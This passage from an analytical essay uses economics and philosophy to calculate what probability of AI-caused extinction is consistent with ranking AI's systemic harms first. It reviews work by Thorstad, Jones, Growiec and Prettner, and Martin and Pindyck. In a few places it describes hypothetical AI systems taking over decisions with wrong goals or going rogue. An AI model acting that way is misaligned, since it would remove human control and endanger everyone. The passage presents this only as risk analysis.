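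If the risk drops to 0.01% per century from the next century on, 0.0001 replaces r in the sum for L. The loss from extinction is then v/0.0001, or 10,000 centuries' worth, and the cap is 1 in 83 million.

The danger might also last longer. If it continues for N centuries, counting this one, and s is the risk per century afterwards, the loss is

v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]/r + (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is the value of the dangerous centuries. The second is the value of the safe future multiplied by the chance of reaching it. With r at 1/6 and s at 0.01%, the results are:

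| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Loss, in centuries' worth | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 83 million |
| 2 | 8,300 | 1 in 69 million |
| 10 | 1,900 | 1 in 16 million |
| 50 | 7 | 1 in 61,000 |

So the reply works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. A drop from 1 in 6 to 0.01% is a reduction by a factor of about 1,700, and Thorstad finds no good argument for a drop that large. Ord hopes humanity will grow wiser and more united, but uniting the world would give the leaders of India or China less than seven times as many people to protect, because each country already contains more than 15% of the world's people.

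Economic growth might do more. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, as people become richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about survival, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but notes that in the model the danger comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave that spending to others. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection against an engineered disease or a hostile AI.

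Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one system able to manage the other risks. This is a serious omission for the cap. The danger from advanced AI may also come mainly during its introduction, in which case a 10% risk this century is weak evidence about the risk in the year 3000.

People who doubt the time of perils may still have to take it into account. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. With a 1% chance of losing 10,000 centuries' worth and a 99% chance of losing six, the expected loss is 106 centuries' worth and the cap is about 1 in 880,000.

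Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replies that 1% needs an argument too. The time of perils hypothesis makes several strong claims, namely that risk is very high now, will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years without exception. Thorstad argues that most detailed stories about the far future deserve a tiny probability, such as one in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Yetter-Chappell answered that such futures are far less credible than the time of perils, and that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works.

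Even a credence well below 1% would matter. With 10,000 centuries at stake, a credence of 0.06% adds six centuries to the expected loss, which equals the entire expected loss under the constant-risk model. Yetter-Chappell seems right that a credence of this size is reasonable for the general idea that humanity will become much safer. It is harder to defend for the claim that this safety will last a million years, and the largest population estimates require it to last even longer.

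Thorstad's better point is that uncertainties multiply. Bostrom's argument from 10¹⁶ future lives can withstand one discount of 99%. But a 99% discount for doubt about the time of perils and another for doubt about the moral theory that counts unborn people would leave 10¹² lives, which raises the cap back to about 1 in a million.

### Discounting future welfare

At a discount rate of 1% a year, welfare a century from now counts for 37% of its value, and welfare two centuries from now for 14%. Even if humanity never goes extinct from other causes, the whole future is then worth only about 1.6 undiscounted centuries, and the cap is 0.0076%. At 3% a year, future generations barely change the cap. At 0.1%, the future is worth 10.5 centuries and the cap is 0.0011%.

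The reason for discounting matters a great deal here. One is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. *High risk, low reward* notes that many philosophers find this hard to justify. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would outweigh about 20,000 equally bad deaths a thousand years from now.

Another reason to discount future lives is that future people may never exist. An analyst can discount for this without being biased towards the present. The discount rate then includes the risk of extinction, and a 0.1% chance each year compounds to about 9.5% per century. If the calculation already includes r, adding the same risk to the discount rate counts it twice.

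Uncertainty about the right rate lowers the cap. The economist Nicholas Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, which makes the future worth about 10.5 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, reports that Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. One-tenth of Stern's rate, 0.01%, makes the future worth about 100 centuries. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average 10.5 and 100, which gives about 55 centuries and a cap of 1 in 460,000. Most of that average comes from the lower rate because it makes the future worth so much more. The same reply quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

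### Giving no weight to creating people

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating more happy people. On this view, a person who never exists has lost nothing, so E returns to the value of present people's lives and the cap returns to 0.012%, however many people the galaxy could hold.

Neutrality about creating people doesn't mean indifference to people who will exist. If AI's systemic harms also cost each of the next 30 billion people $1,000, those losses belong in S, because the people will be there to suffer them. S rises from $10 trillion to $40 trillion and the cap to 0.048%. Neutrality can therefore raise the cap above its value in the reference case, since it counts lasting harms to future people but not the loss of future people themselves. (Policies also affect who meets whom and who is born, so it is hard to say that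 a particular future person would have been better off without a given policy.)

Extinction might still be worse than the deaths it causes. It would end every language, science and tradition, and cut short the projects that earlier generations handed down. These losses don't depend on counting unborn people, but nobody has found a convincing way to quantify them. If people now alive would regard the end of humanity as ten times as bad as their own deaths, the cap would fall to 0.0012%.

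### Doubt about whether the future is good

The large population estimates lower the cap only if future lives are worth living on balance. Wars, oppression or suffering on a large scale could make the future worse than no future at all. If the future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is 20% of the optimistic figure, and the cap with 10¹⁶ lives rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 2 billion.

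This adjustment makes the calculation unstable when the probability of a good future is near 50%, where the cap depends on differences of a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Nobody can judge the distant future that precisely. At exactly 50%, the good and bad futures cancel and the cap returns to 0.012%. At 50.0001%, it falls to 0.0035%. At 49.9999%, the expected suffering outweighs the value of all present lives, so extinction counts as a gain and no longer limits the ranking.

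Few people who rank systemic harms first would want to defend that ranking by arguing that extinction might be good. Still, anyone who relies on 10¹⁶ lives is also confidently assuming that those lives will be good. Thorstad adds that earlier estimates overlooked several important factors, which suggests that current ones overlook others. This is a good reason to distrust a cap of 1 in 10 billion, but it doesn't show whether the true cap is higher or lower.

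### Pascal's wager

With enough future lives at stake, almost any probability of extinction outweighs almost any systemic harm. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues criticize this reasoning in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema responding to the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the punishment for disbelief would be infinite. They argue that anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad has ended the debate, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity.

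Richards and colleagues don't claim that extinction by AI is impossible, but they think it extremely unlikely. A rogue AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs until machines could run the whole economy, and people would have many chances to notice the danger and step in before then. There are also limits on how many laws governments can pass and how many problems researchers can study. Societies already spend little on preventing asteroid strikes, which could also cause human extinction, because a strike is so improbable. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue, but not as a global priority.

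The objection to infinite costs is sound. An infinite E makes the cap exactly zero for AI and for every other conceivable route to extinction, so it can't help anyone choose among them. Some longtermists do argue from infinite costs. Thorstad quotes a blogger who reasons that any chance of infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number of future people infinite.

But the caps in this section, like the reference cap, come from finite losses. When E is finite, the probability matters, as Richards and colleagues want it to when they criticise Pascal for ignoring probabilities. "Extremely unlikely" therefore needs a number. A risk of 1 in a billion per year, about the natural risk from large asteroids, comes to 1 in 50 million over twenty years. That is far below the reference cap, but 200 times the cap with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives.

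They also ask why people who believe in the risk don't demand an end to all AI research, or even the bombing of data centres. They suspect that most researchers consider extinction remote, since most reject such measures. This doesn't follow, because someone could think extinction fairly likely and still oppose bombing data centres on the grounds that it might start a war or wouldn't work.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

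Fanaticism is philosophers' term for the view that a tiny chance of a vast enough gain is better than a modest gain that is certain. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives the example of a society that spends $1 billion on a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people now.

One remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton, a philosopher who defends this approach, sets the threshold at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. According to *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the Marquis de Condorcet recommended about 1 in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel recommended 1 in a million.

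Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2021 why such a rule is hard to accept. A 99% chance of saving ten million lives seems better than saving a million for certain, and a slightly smaller chance of saving a hundred million seems better still. If each step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the lives by ten, the chance of success after 2,000 steps is about 2 in a billion. Anyone who prefers saving the original million must either reject one of the steps, although each looks like an excellent trade, or deny that a series of improvements always ends in something better than the start. Hayden Wilkinson (2022) adds that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes make judgements that they know they would reject if they learned more, and concludes that accepting fanaticism is less bad than rejecting it.

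Monton's side has intuition in its favour, and hardly anyone would really trade a million lives for a 2 in a billion chance of anything. For the cap, however, the dispute matters only within a limited range. If the probability of extinction is below the threshold, it counts as zero and the ranking stands, however large E is. If it is above the threshold, it counts in full. The effective cap is therefore whichever is larger, the threshold or S/(S + E):

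| Threshold | Only people now alive | 10¹⁶ future lives | 10³⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 10 billion | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Monton, 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 10 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Borel, 1 in a million | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Condorcet, 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

None of the thresholds raises the cap for people now alive. A 0.1% chance that AI causes extinction within twenty years is a hundred times even Condorcet's threshold, so someone who believes the chance is that high can't use that threshold to defend the ranking.

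Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about prevention. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, they note that people sensibly wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles or a seat belt to drive 500 miles, though each trip carries only a 1 in a million risk of death. They think $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, which is no smaller than Condorcet's threshold.

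Thorstad replies that the relevant probability can be much smaller. For the benefit to be vast, extinction must be a real danger, the spending must prevent it, and humanity must then survive and multiply for an enormous time. The chance of all three could fall below even Monton's threshold, which is a reason to leave the largest futures out of E. Leaving them out can raise the cap back to 0.012%, but no higher, because the deaths of people now alive don't depend on what happens in the far future.

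Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how the analyst divides it up. An extinction risk of 1 in 5 million per year is below Borel's threshold, but over twenty years it adds up to 4 in a million, which is above it. Dividing the same risk by cause, with one probability for engineered diseases and another for automated weapons, could also make each part small enough to ignore. To use a threshold fairly, the analyst has to apply it to the whole probability of AI-caused extinction over the same window as the systemic harms.

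## How aversion to large losses changes the cap

The reference case puts the cost of extinction at $83,000 trillion, nearly 700 years of world output and more than anyone could ever pay. Multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the number of people alive is reliable only for small risks.

### A price for small risks

Martin and Pindyck explain in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019) that the VSL doesn't measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death, and that the VSL summed over a country's population can easily exceed the country's output over the next forty years.

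*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle collider in court, multiplies $5 million by a world population of six billion anyway, which gives $30,000 trillion. It rejects Posner's lower values for tiny risks, arguing that a life is worth the same however likely its loss is. This is a fair point about lives, but a dollar price also depends on how much people need their money, and that changes when they have to give up a large part of what they own.

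The amount people would pay to avoid a risk of death may stay roughly proportional to the risk even above the usual limit of about 1 in 1,000. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) reports the prices one expert put on avoiding risks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, all within a factor of two of about $20 million per life. But this was one person answering hypothetical questions, and few people could pay the $1 million that this rate implies for a 1 in 20 risk.

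At the reference cap, the risk is small enough that proportional payment is a good approximation, and people would have to pay only $10 trillion in total. The approximation becomes doubtful for caps of 1% or more.

### What people could pay and what they would demand

We could set E, the loss from certain extinction, at the most people could pay to prevent it. If everyone gave up everything they produced for forty years, they would raise about $4,800 trillion, which raises the cap to 0.21%. If they kept half to live on, the cap would be 0.41%.

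The other way is to ask how much compensation people would demand to accept extinction. According to slides published by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), wealth limits what people can pay to avoid a large risk, but the compensation they demand could be infinite. Money is no use to someone who is certain to die, and extinction would leave no heirs. If no sum is enough, E is infinite and the cap is zero.

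Both calculations multiply the price of certain death by a small probability, but people don't value small risks that way. At a VSL of $1.3 million, the figure adjusted to world incomes, people would pay about $2,700 each to avoid a 0.21% risk. That totals $22 trillion, more than twice the systemic loss of $10 trillion, so a cap of 0.21% is too high by this measure. The infinite price is just as misleading, because people who would refuse any sum to die for certain still accept small risks of death for ordinary wages.

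*Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which people were offered $220,000 to swallow one of a billion pills, one of which was deadly. About half refused. At a VSL of $10 million, a 1 in a billion risk of death is worth one cent. Anyone who refused because of the risk alone would have to value their life at more than $220 trillion, and applying that value to everyone's life would lower the cap to 1 in 180 billion. But people routinely take larger risks for much less money, so the refusals probably reflect dread or distrust of the pill more than a considered price for a life.

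Compensation is arguably the fairer measure when developers impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. But people haven't agreed to surveillance or biased decisions either, so anyone who uses compensation to price extinction has to price systemic harms the same way.

### Diminishing marginal utility

People can pay only a limited amount because each dollar they give up hurts more than the one before. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility measures how well off someone is. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of a person's consumption. Cutting consumption from $40,000 to $20,000 then does as much harm as cutting it by another $6,667, to $13,333.

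The usual measure of this curvature is γ (gamma), which is 2 in the example. When γ is 1, the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to consumption, as in the earlier adjustments for income.

In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) assume a death rate of 0.81% and a loss of 14.5 years of life per victim, and value each of those years at six years' consumption. Multiplying the three gives 70.5% of one year's consumption as the most that society should give up to prevent the deaths. Including curvature, with γ at 2, lowers the figure to 41.3%.

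For γ = 2, the formula replaces the simple product α with α/(1 + α). If extinction would take forty years of life from each person, a 1% risk gives a product of 2.4 years' consumption, which nobody could pay out of a single year. The formula reduces this to 71% of one year's consumption. At the reference cap, it only reduces 2.9% to 2.8%.

The same assumptions show how far payment and compensation can diverge. Let c be a person's consumption as a multiple of its present level, and let utility be 7 − 1/c, with death counting as zero. Life at today's consumption then has a utility of 6, and a year of it is worth six years' consumption. If changes in consumption last for life, the two prices are:

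| Risk of death | Largest cut in consumption to avoid it | Smallest rise in consumption to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 14% | 46% | 4,200% |
| 20% | 55% | No rise is enough |
| 100% | 86% | No rise is enough |

The two prices are almost identical at the reference cap, so the choice between them makes little difference there. Above a risk of 1 in 7, no compensation is enough, because even unlimited consumption can raise utility only from 6 to 7. The price is then infinite, even though the loss from death is still only 6. In *Policymaking for posterity*, Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) likewise conclude that even human extinction does not merit infinite negative utility.

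Measuring the two losses in utility therefore avoids both the artificial ceiling and the infinity. Extinction takes forty years of life from each person, worth 240 years of consumption. A systemic loss of $10 trillion is about one month of world output. If we treat output as consumption, the cap is 1/12 of a year divided by 240 years, or 0.035%. This is about three times the reference cap, because this calculation values a year of life at six times average world output per person, or about $87,000, while the reference case uses $250,000.

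Curvature can also make systemic harms count for more. If a $10 trillion loss takes 0.4% of everyone's consumption, the simple sum is nearly right. If the same loss falls on people who each lose half their consumption, it does twice as much harm when γ is 2, which doubles the cap. Aversion to large losses is therefore a reason to worry about mass layoffs as well as extinction.

### Jones on growth and extinction

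In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In the first of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. The best policy is to keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of 10% growth to 1% risk. Jones starts from the American figure, which is six times a year's consumption. As people grow richer, the gamble becomes less attractive, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying.

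With γ at 1, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. With γ at 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. If each year of use carries a 2% risk, they should never turn the AI on, because the 10% growth rate divided by the 2% risk is five, which is less than six.

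Jones's second model has a single extinction risk at the start, followed by permanently faster growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting, first for 10% growth, then for a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once, and finally for 10% growth with the ordinary death rate cut in half:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
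|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does. The 7.1% limit is half the 1 in 7 from the simpler calculation, because people who turn down the AI still get 2% growth.

Longer lives make far more difference to the acceptable risk. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The curvature of utility doesn't reduce this benefit, because years of life gained and years lost to extinction are measured in the same unit. When Jones also gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk for a singularity that halves the death rate rises above 90%.

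The 33% in the first model depends on the assumption that there is no growth without AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows 2% growth whenever the AI is off. In the case where this matters most, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15.

Jones's figures also describe Americans with average consumption of about $40,000. With γ at 2, utility reaches zero at a seventh of that, about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and applying the formula to them unchanged would count their lives as worse than death. This is a good reason not to treat Jones's limits as the risk that the whole world should accept. Jones presents the models as a way to see what the answer depends on, and describes the annual risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up".

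### Growiec and Prettner's thresholds

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add the possibility that extinction comes late. In their scenarios, transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people, may or may not arrive, and if it does, it may or may not take over the important decisions. If it takes over with the wrong goals, extinction follows at once. If its goals start out right but people cannot correct them when circumstances change, extinction follows later. Lasting abundance comes only if AI takes over with good goals and people can still correct them.

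They calculate the probability of extinction as

p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄],

where the four probabilities are for the AI arriving, taking over, having the wrong goals, and being impossible to correct. If each is 50%, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner do not try to estimate the true values. They ask what risk a planner who cared about human welfare would tolerate in return for faster growth.

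The baseline sets γ at 1.5 and discounts the future at 3% a year. Growth is 30% a year after a takeover and 1.75% without one. The planner accepts a one-off risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. For extinction fifty years after the takeover, the limit is 1.2%, on top of a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction. The delayed limit is higher mainly because discounting at 3% a year leaves everything after year fifty with only 22% of its full weight. The planner would still go ahead if extinction were certain but at least 196 years away.

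Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, if nobody could stop the AI, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year for ever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This result uses γ = 1, because with more curvature people would give up almost everything. It also assumes 30% growth and 3% discounting. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at that growth rate consumption would return to today's level in about seven years.

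The 0.28% threshold is much less robust. The paper's thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that level is $1 a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, whereas Jones uses six, based on American evidence. Using Jones's figure and changing nothing else raises the threshold from 0.28% to about 16%.

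The same problem explains why their threshold falls from 45% when γ is 1 to about 0.001% when γ is 2. Raising γ in their model also raises the value of a year of life, from 11 years' consumption to 47,000. Jones keeps that value at six years' consumption whatever γ is, which makes the effect of curvature easier to see. Valuing a year of life at six years' consumption lowers the 87.5% only to 80%, so the conclusion that people would pay a great deal to avoid a 10% risk has much better support than the conclusion that they should tolerate no more than 0.28%.

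### From AI's benefits to its systemic harms

Both papers weigh extinction against AI's benefits rather than its systemic harms, so neither 4% nor 0.28% is a cap on the extinction probability implied by the ranking. Their limits are high because those benefits are enormous. Someone could accept a 4% risk of extinction in exchange for permanent 10% growth and still consider that risk far worse than a $10 trillion loss from bias and unemployment.

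Valuing a year of life at six years' consumption gives the cap of 0.035%. Growiec and Prettner's value of 430 years lowers the cap to about 1 in 210,000, and their value of 47,000 years lowers it to about 1 in 23 million. Both of their values rest on an implausible subsistence level, so they are weak grounds for rejecting the ranking.

Jones's result about longer lives also applies to systemic harms. Curvature does not affect the 0.03% cap for 100 million lost years of life, because both losses in that comparison are years of life.

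Jones's models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different. One reason, given in Growiec and Prettner's earlier paper *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too.

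Aversion to risk, which Kent invoked in the collider debate, is another reason for a lower cap. Suppose the badness of a disaster grows with the number of deaths raised to the power 1.2. Each death in an extinction then counts as much as 96 separate deaths, and the reference cap falls to about 1 in 800,000. The power 1.2 is invented, but even mild aversion to losing everyone at once can change the cap more than most disputes about the VSL would.

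### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

The cap compares two losses by valuing each one separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can be a mistake when the losses are large, because paying to avert one catastrophe leaves people poorer and less willing to pay to avert the next.

In their simplest example, people live through two periods, and two catastrophes will each halve consumption in the second period unless averted. With γ at 2 and consumption starting at 1, the utility of each period is −1 divided by consumption. If both catastrophes happen, consumption falls to a quarter and total utility is −1 − 4 = −5. Averting one of them raises the total to −3. People would give up to 40% of their consumption in both periods for this, since −3 ÷ 0.6 = −5.

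If the second catastrophe did not exist, people would pay only 33% of their consumption to avert the first. The threat of the second makes them expect to be poorer, so they place a higher value on what they can save. But averting both is worth 60% of consumption, not 80%.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. People should then avert only one, even though each looks worth averting by itself, because utility is −4.62 if they avert one and −4.73 if they avert both. It isn't always right to start with the most serious catastrophe, either. Martin and Pindyck give a case with three catastrophes in which the first would be the best one to avert alone, but the best plan is to avert the other two and accept the first.

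Their 2019 paper is closer to the comparison between extinction and systemic harms because it considers both pandemics that kill people and economic disasters that reduce consumption. They found that people should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption to prevent future pandemics, partly because the threat of either kind of disaster makes it more valuable to prevent the other.

With Jones's formula, the effect is the opposite. Suppose a systemic harm would cut everyone's consumption by a third for life, and there is also a 10% risk of extinction. People would give up 33% of consumption to avoid the harm alone and 37.5% to avoid the extinction risk alone. They would give up 51% to avoid both, well below the combined 71%. If nobody prevents the systemic harm, they would give up only 27% to avoid the extinction risk. In Martin and Pindyck's model, a life is worth seven times lifetime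 consumption however poor people become, while in Jones's formula the multiple falls as they get poorer.

This interaction changes the cap only slightly. In the example, the ordinary formula gives a cap of 7.7%. That formula uses a value of 6 for each life lost, but people living with the systemic harm would have a utility of 5.5. Using 5.5 for the value of preventing extinction raises the cap to 8.3%. In the reference case, where the systemic harm reduces consumption by about 0.4%, the correction changes the cap by less than a thousandth of its value.

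The interaction matters more for deciding how many dangers to tackle. Martin and Pindyck imagine a large number of small, independent catastrophes, each of which would cost 1.5% of consumption to avert and bring a benefit worth 2%. The best number to avert is 17 when γ is 2 and only nine when γ is 3, even though all of them pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Narayanan and Kapoor list eleven systemic harms. If each had these costs and benefits and γ were 3, a government should avert only nine of them.

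## The cap when the question is where the next dollar goes

Spending on an enormous problem can be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce it. If systemic harms come first only because the next dollar achieves more there, the ranking implies a different cap on the probability of extinction.

### The tractability ratio

Suppose a given sum would remove either a fraction a of the systemic loss or a fraction b of the extinction risk. Spent on systemic harms, it saves aS. Spent on extinction, it lowers the probability by bp and saves bpE. Systemic harms come first while aS is the larger saving, which means

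p < (a/b) × (S/E).

The fraction a/b is the tractability ratio. If the sum removes 1% of the systemic loss but only 0.01% of the extinction risk, the ratio is 100, and the reference cap rises from 0.012% to 1.2%. If the two percentages are the other way round, the ratio is 1/100 and the cap falls to about 1 in 830,000. (For ratios in the thousands the approximation fails, and the exact cap is aS/(aS + bE).)

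It is hard to say even whether the ratio is above or below one. Regulators have worked on discrimination and unemployment for decades and can often measure whether a programme helps, while nobody can observe an extinction that safety research prevented. But systemic harms arise in thousands of workplaces and government offices, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede something similar in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think the US government is bad at the legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies that this requires, whereas the executive branch can restrict AI companies on its own. They still prefer resilience because they expect restrictions to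 be costly and easy to get around.

In the formula, b and p matter only through their product, which is the absolute fall in the probability of extinction. Someone who puts that probability at 10% can still rank systemic harms first if they think money would hardly change it. A ranking by the next dollar therefore implies no cap on the probability until its defender says how much of the risk prevention can remove. If $1 billion spent on systemic harms saves $10 billion, it is better spent there as long as the same $1 billion would lower the probability of extinction by less than 1 in 8.3 million.

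Both fractions also change as spending grows, because the first billion dollars spent on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. A good funder would keep moving money to the better use until the next dollar did equally well in either place, so ranking systemic harms first need not mean spending only on them.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) models what prevention is worth, starting from a comparison with COVID-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

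In the model, people divide their income between consumption and prevention for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period, extinction either happens or doesn't. The best plan is to keep adding to prevention until the last dollar costs people as much in lost consumption as it gains them in safety. Jones writes this first-order condition as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income that goes to prevention, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. The elasticity η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes a risk of 1% and a v of 180, since $10 million is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. With an elasticity of 0.01, which Jones considers a low figure, the result is

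0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model, the elasticity varies with spending, so each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that maximum, leaving 0.75%. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best plan is to spend 8.3% of GDP a year. Neither calculation gives any weight to future generations.

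More effective prevention doesn't always call for more spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove 50% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is 15.8%. If it would remove only 20%, the best share falls to 7.2%. If it would remove 80%, the share also falls, to 12.5%, because less money is enough.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

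### Why the best spending can be zero

On Jones's curve, the first dollar removes a limited amount of risk. If the risk is small enough, that dollar is worth more as consumption, and so is every dollar after it. The best spending is zero when

α × φ × δ₀ × v < 1,

where δ₀ is the risk before any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. In the baseline φ is 0.5. A year's GDP halves the removable risk and the period lasts ten years, so α is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. The value of life falls from 180 to about 122, because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives and Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. The threshold is therefore

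1 / (6.93 × 0.5 × 122) ≈ 0.24%.

The paper's approximation uses 5 for α and 120 for v, which gives a threshold of 0.33%. With the exact formula, the threshold rises to 0.73% if spending a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk, and falls to 0.10% if it removes 80%.

Whether a threshold exists depends on the shape of the curve. If the first few million dollars bought very large reductions in risk, as they might in a field where few people had worked, some spending would be worthwhile at almost any risk above zero.

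All these thresholds appear to be ten times too low, because the model compares the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. The mismatch arises because the model measures income in ten-year blocks but the value of life in single years of consumption.

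If the cost counts in all ten years, the baseline threshold is 2.4%, and the best spending at a 1% risk is zero. It would take a 5% risk to justify spending 8.3% of GDP, and a 10% risk to justify 15.8%. The rough calculation changes too, since 1.8% of one year's GDP, spread over ten years, is 0.18% a year.

Jones's August 2025 slides use the same equations. The paper later became a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and its abstract keeps the draft's claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion and said that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That may well be true even after the correction, because 0.18% of GDP is about $56 billion a year. But the baseline curve no longer supports his claim, which depends on the assumed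 elasticity of 0.01.

### From Jones's threshold back to the cap

Jones compares extinction prevention with ordinary consumption, so the threshold doesn't cap the extinction risk consistent with ranking systemic harms first. For prevention to match a programme that saves $10 of systemic loss for every dollar spent, the extinction risk would have to be ten times the threshold.

It also matters whose lives count. Jones's figures are American and count only the lives of the people who pay for prevention. Shulman and Thornley point out that a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

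The table values each person in the world at $10 million and uses three estimates of how much $1 billion of prevention reduces the risk. The first is Jones's baseline, in which spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, removes a quarter of the extinction risk. The second is Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate that $400 billion would remove 0.1 percentage points from a 1.85% risk of global catastrophe. The third is their preferred estimate, which is five times as high as the second.

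| Share of extinction risk that $1 billion removes | Cap if $1 billion saves $1 billion of systemic loss | Cap if it saves $10 billion | Cap if it saves $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0011% | 0.11% | 1.1% | 9.7% |
| 0.014% | 0.0089% | 0.089% | 0.88% |
| 0.068% | 0.0018% | 0.018% | 0.18% |

The largest cap is more than 5,000 times the smallest. The two lower rows probably overstate what money can do about AI, because most of Shulman and Thornley's plan consists of well-understood measures against pandemics. None of the three estimates is based on a measured effect. Anyone defending the ranking with a cap of 1% or more has to argue for an estimate close to the top row's and show that work on systemic harms produces benefits worth at least ten times its cost.

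### Urgency and the value of waiting

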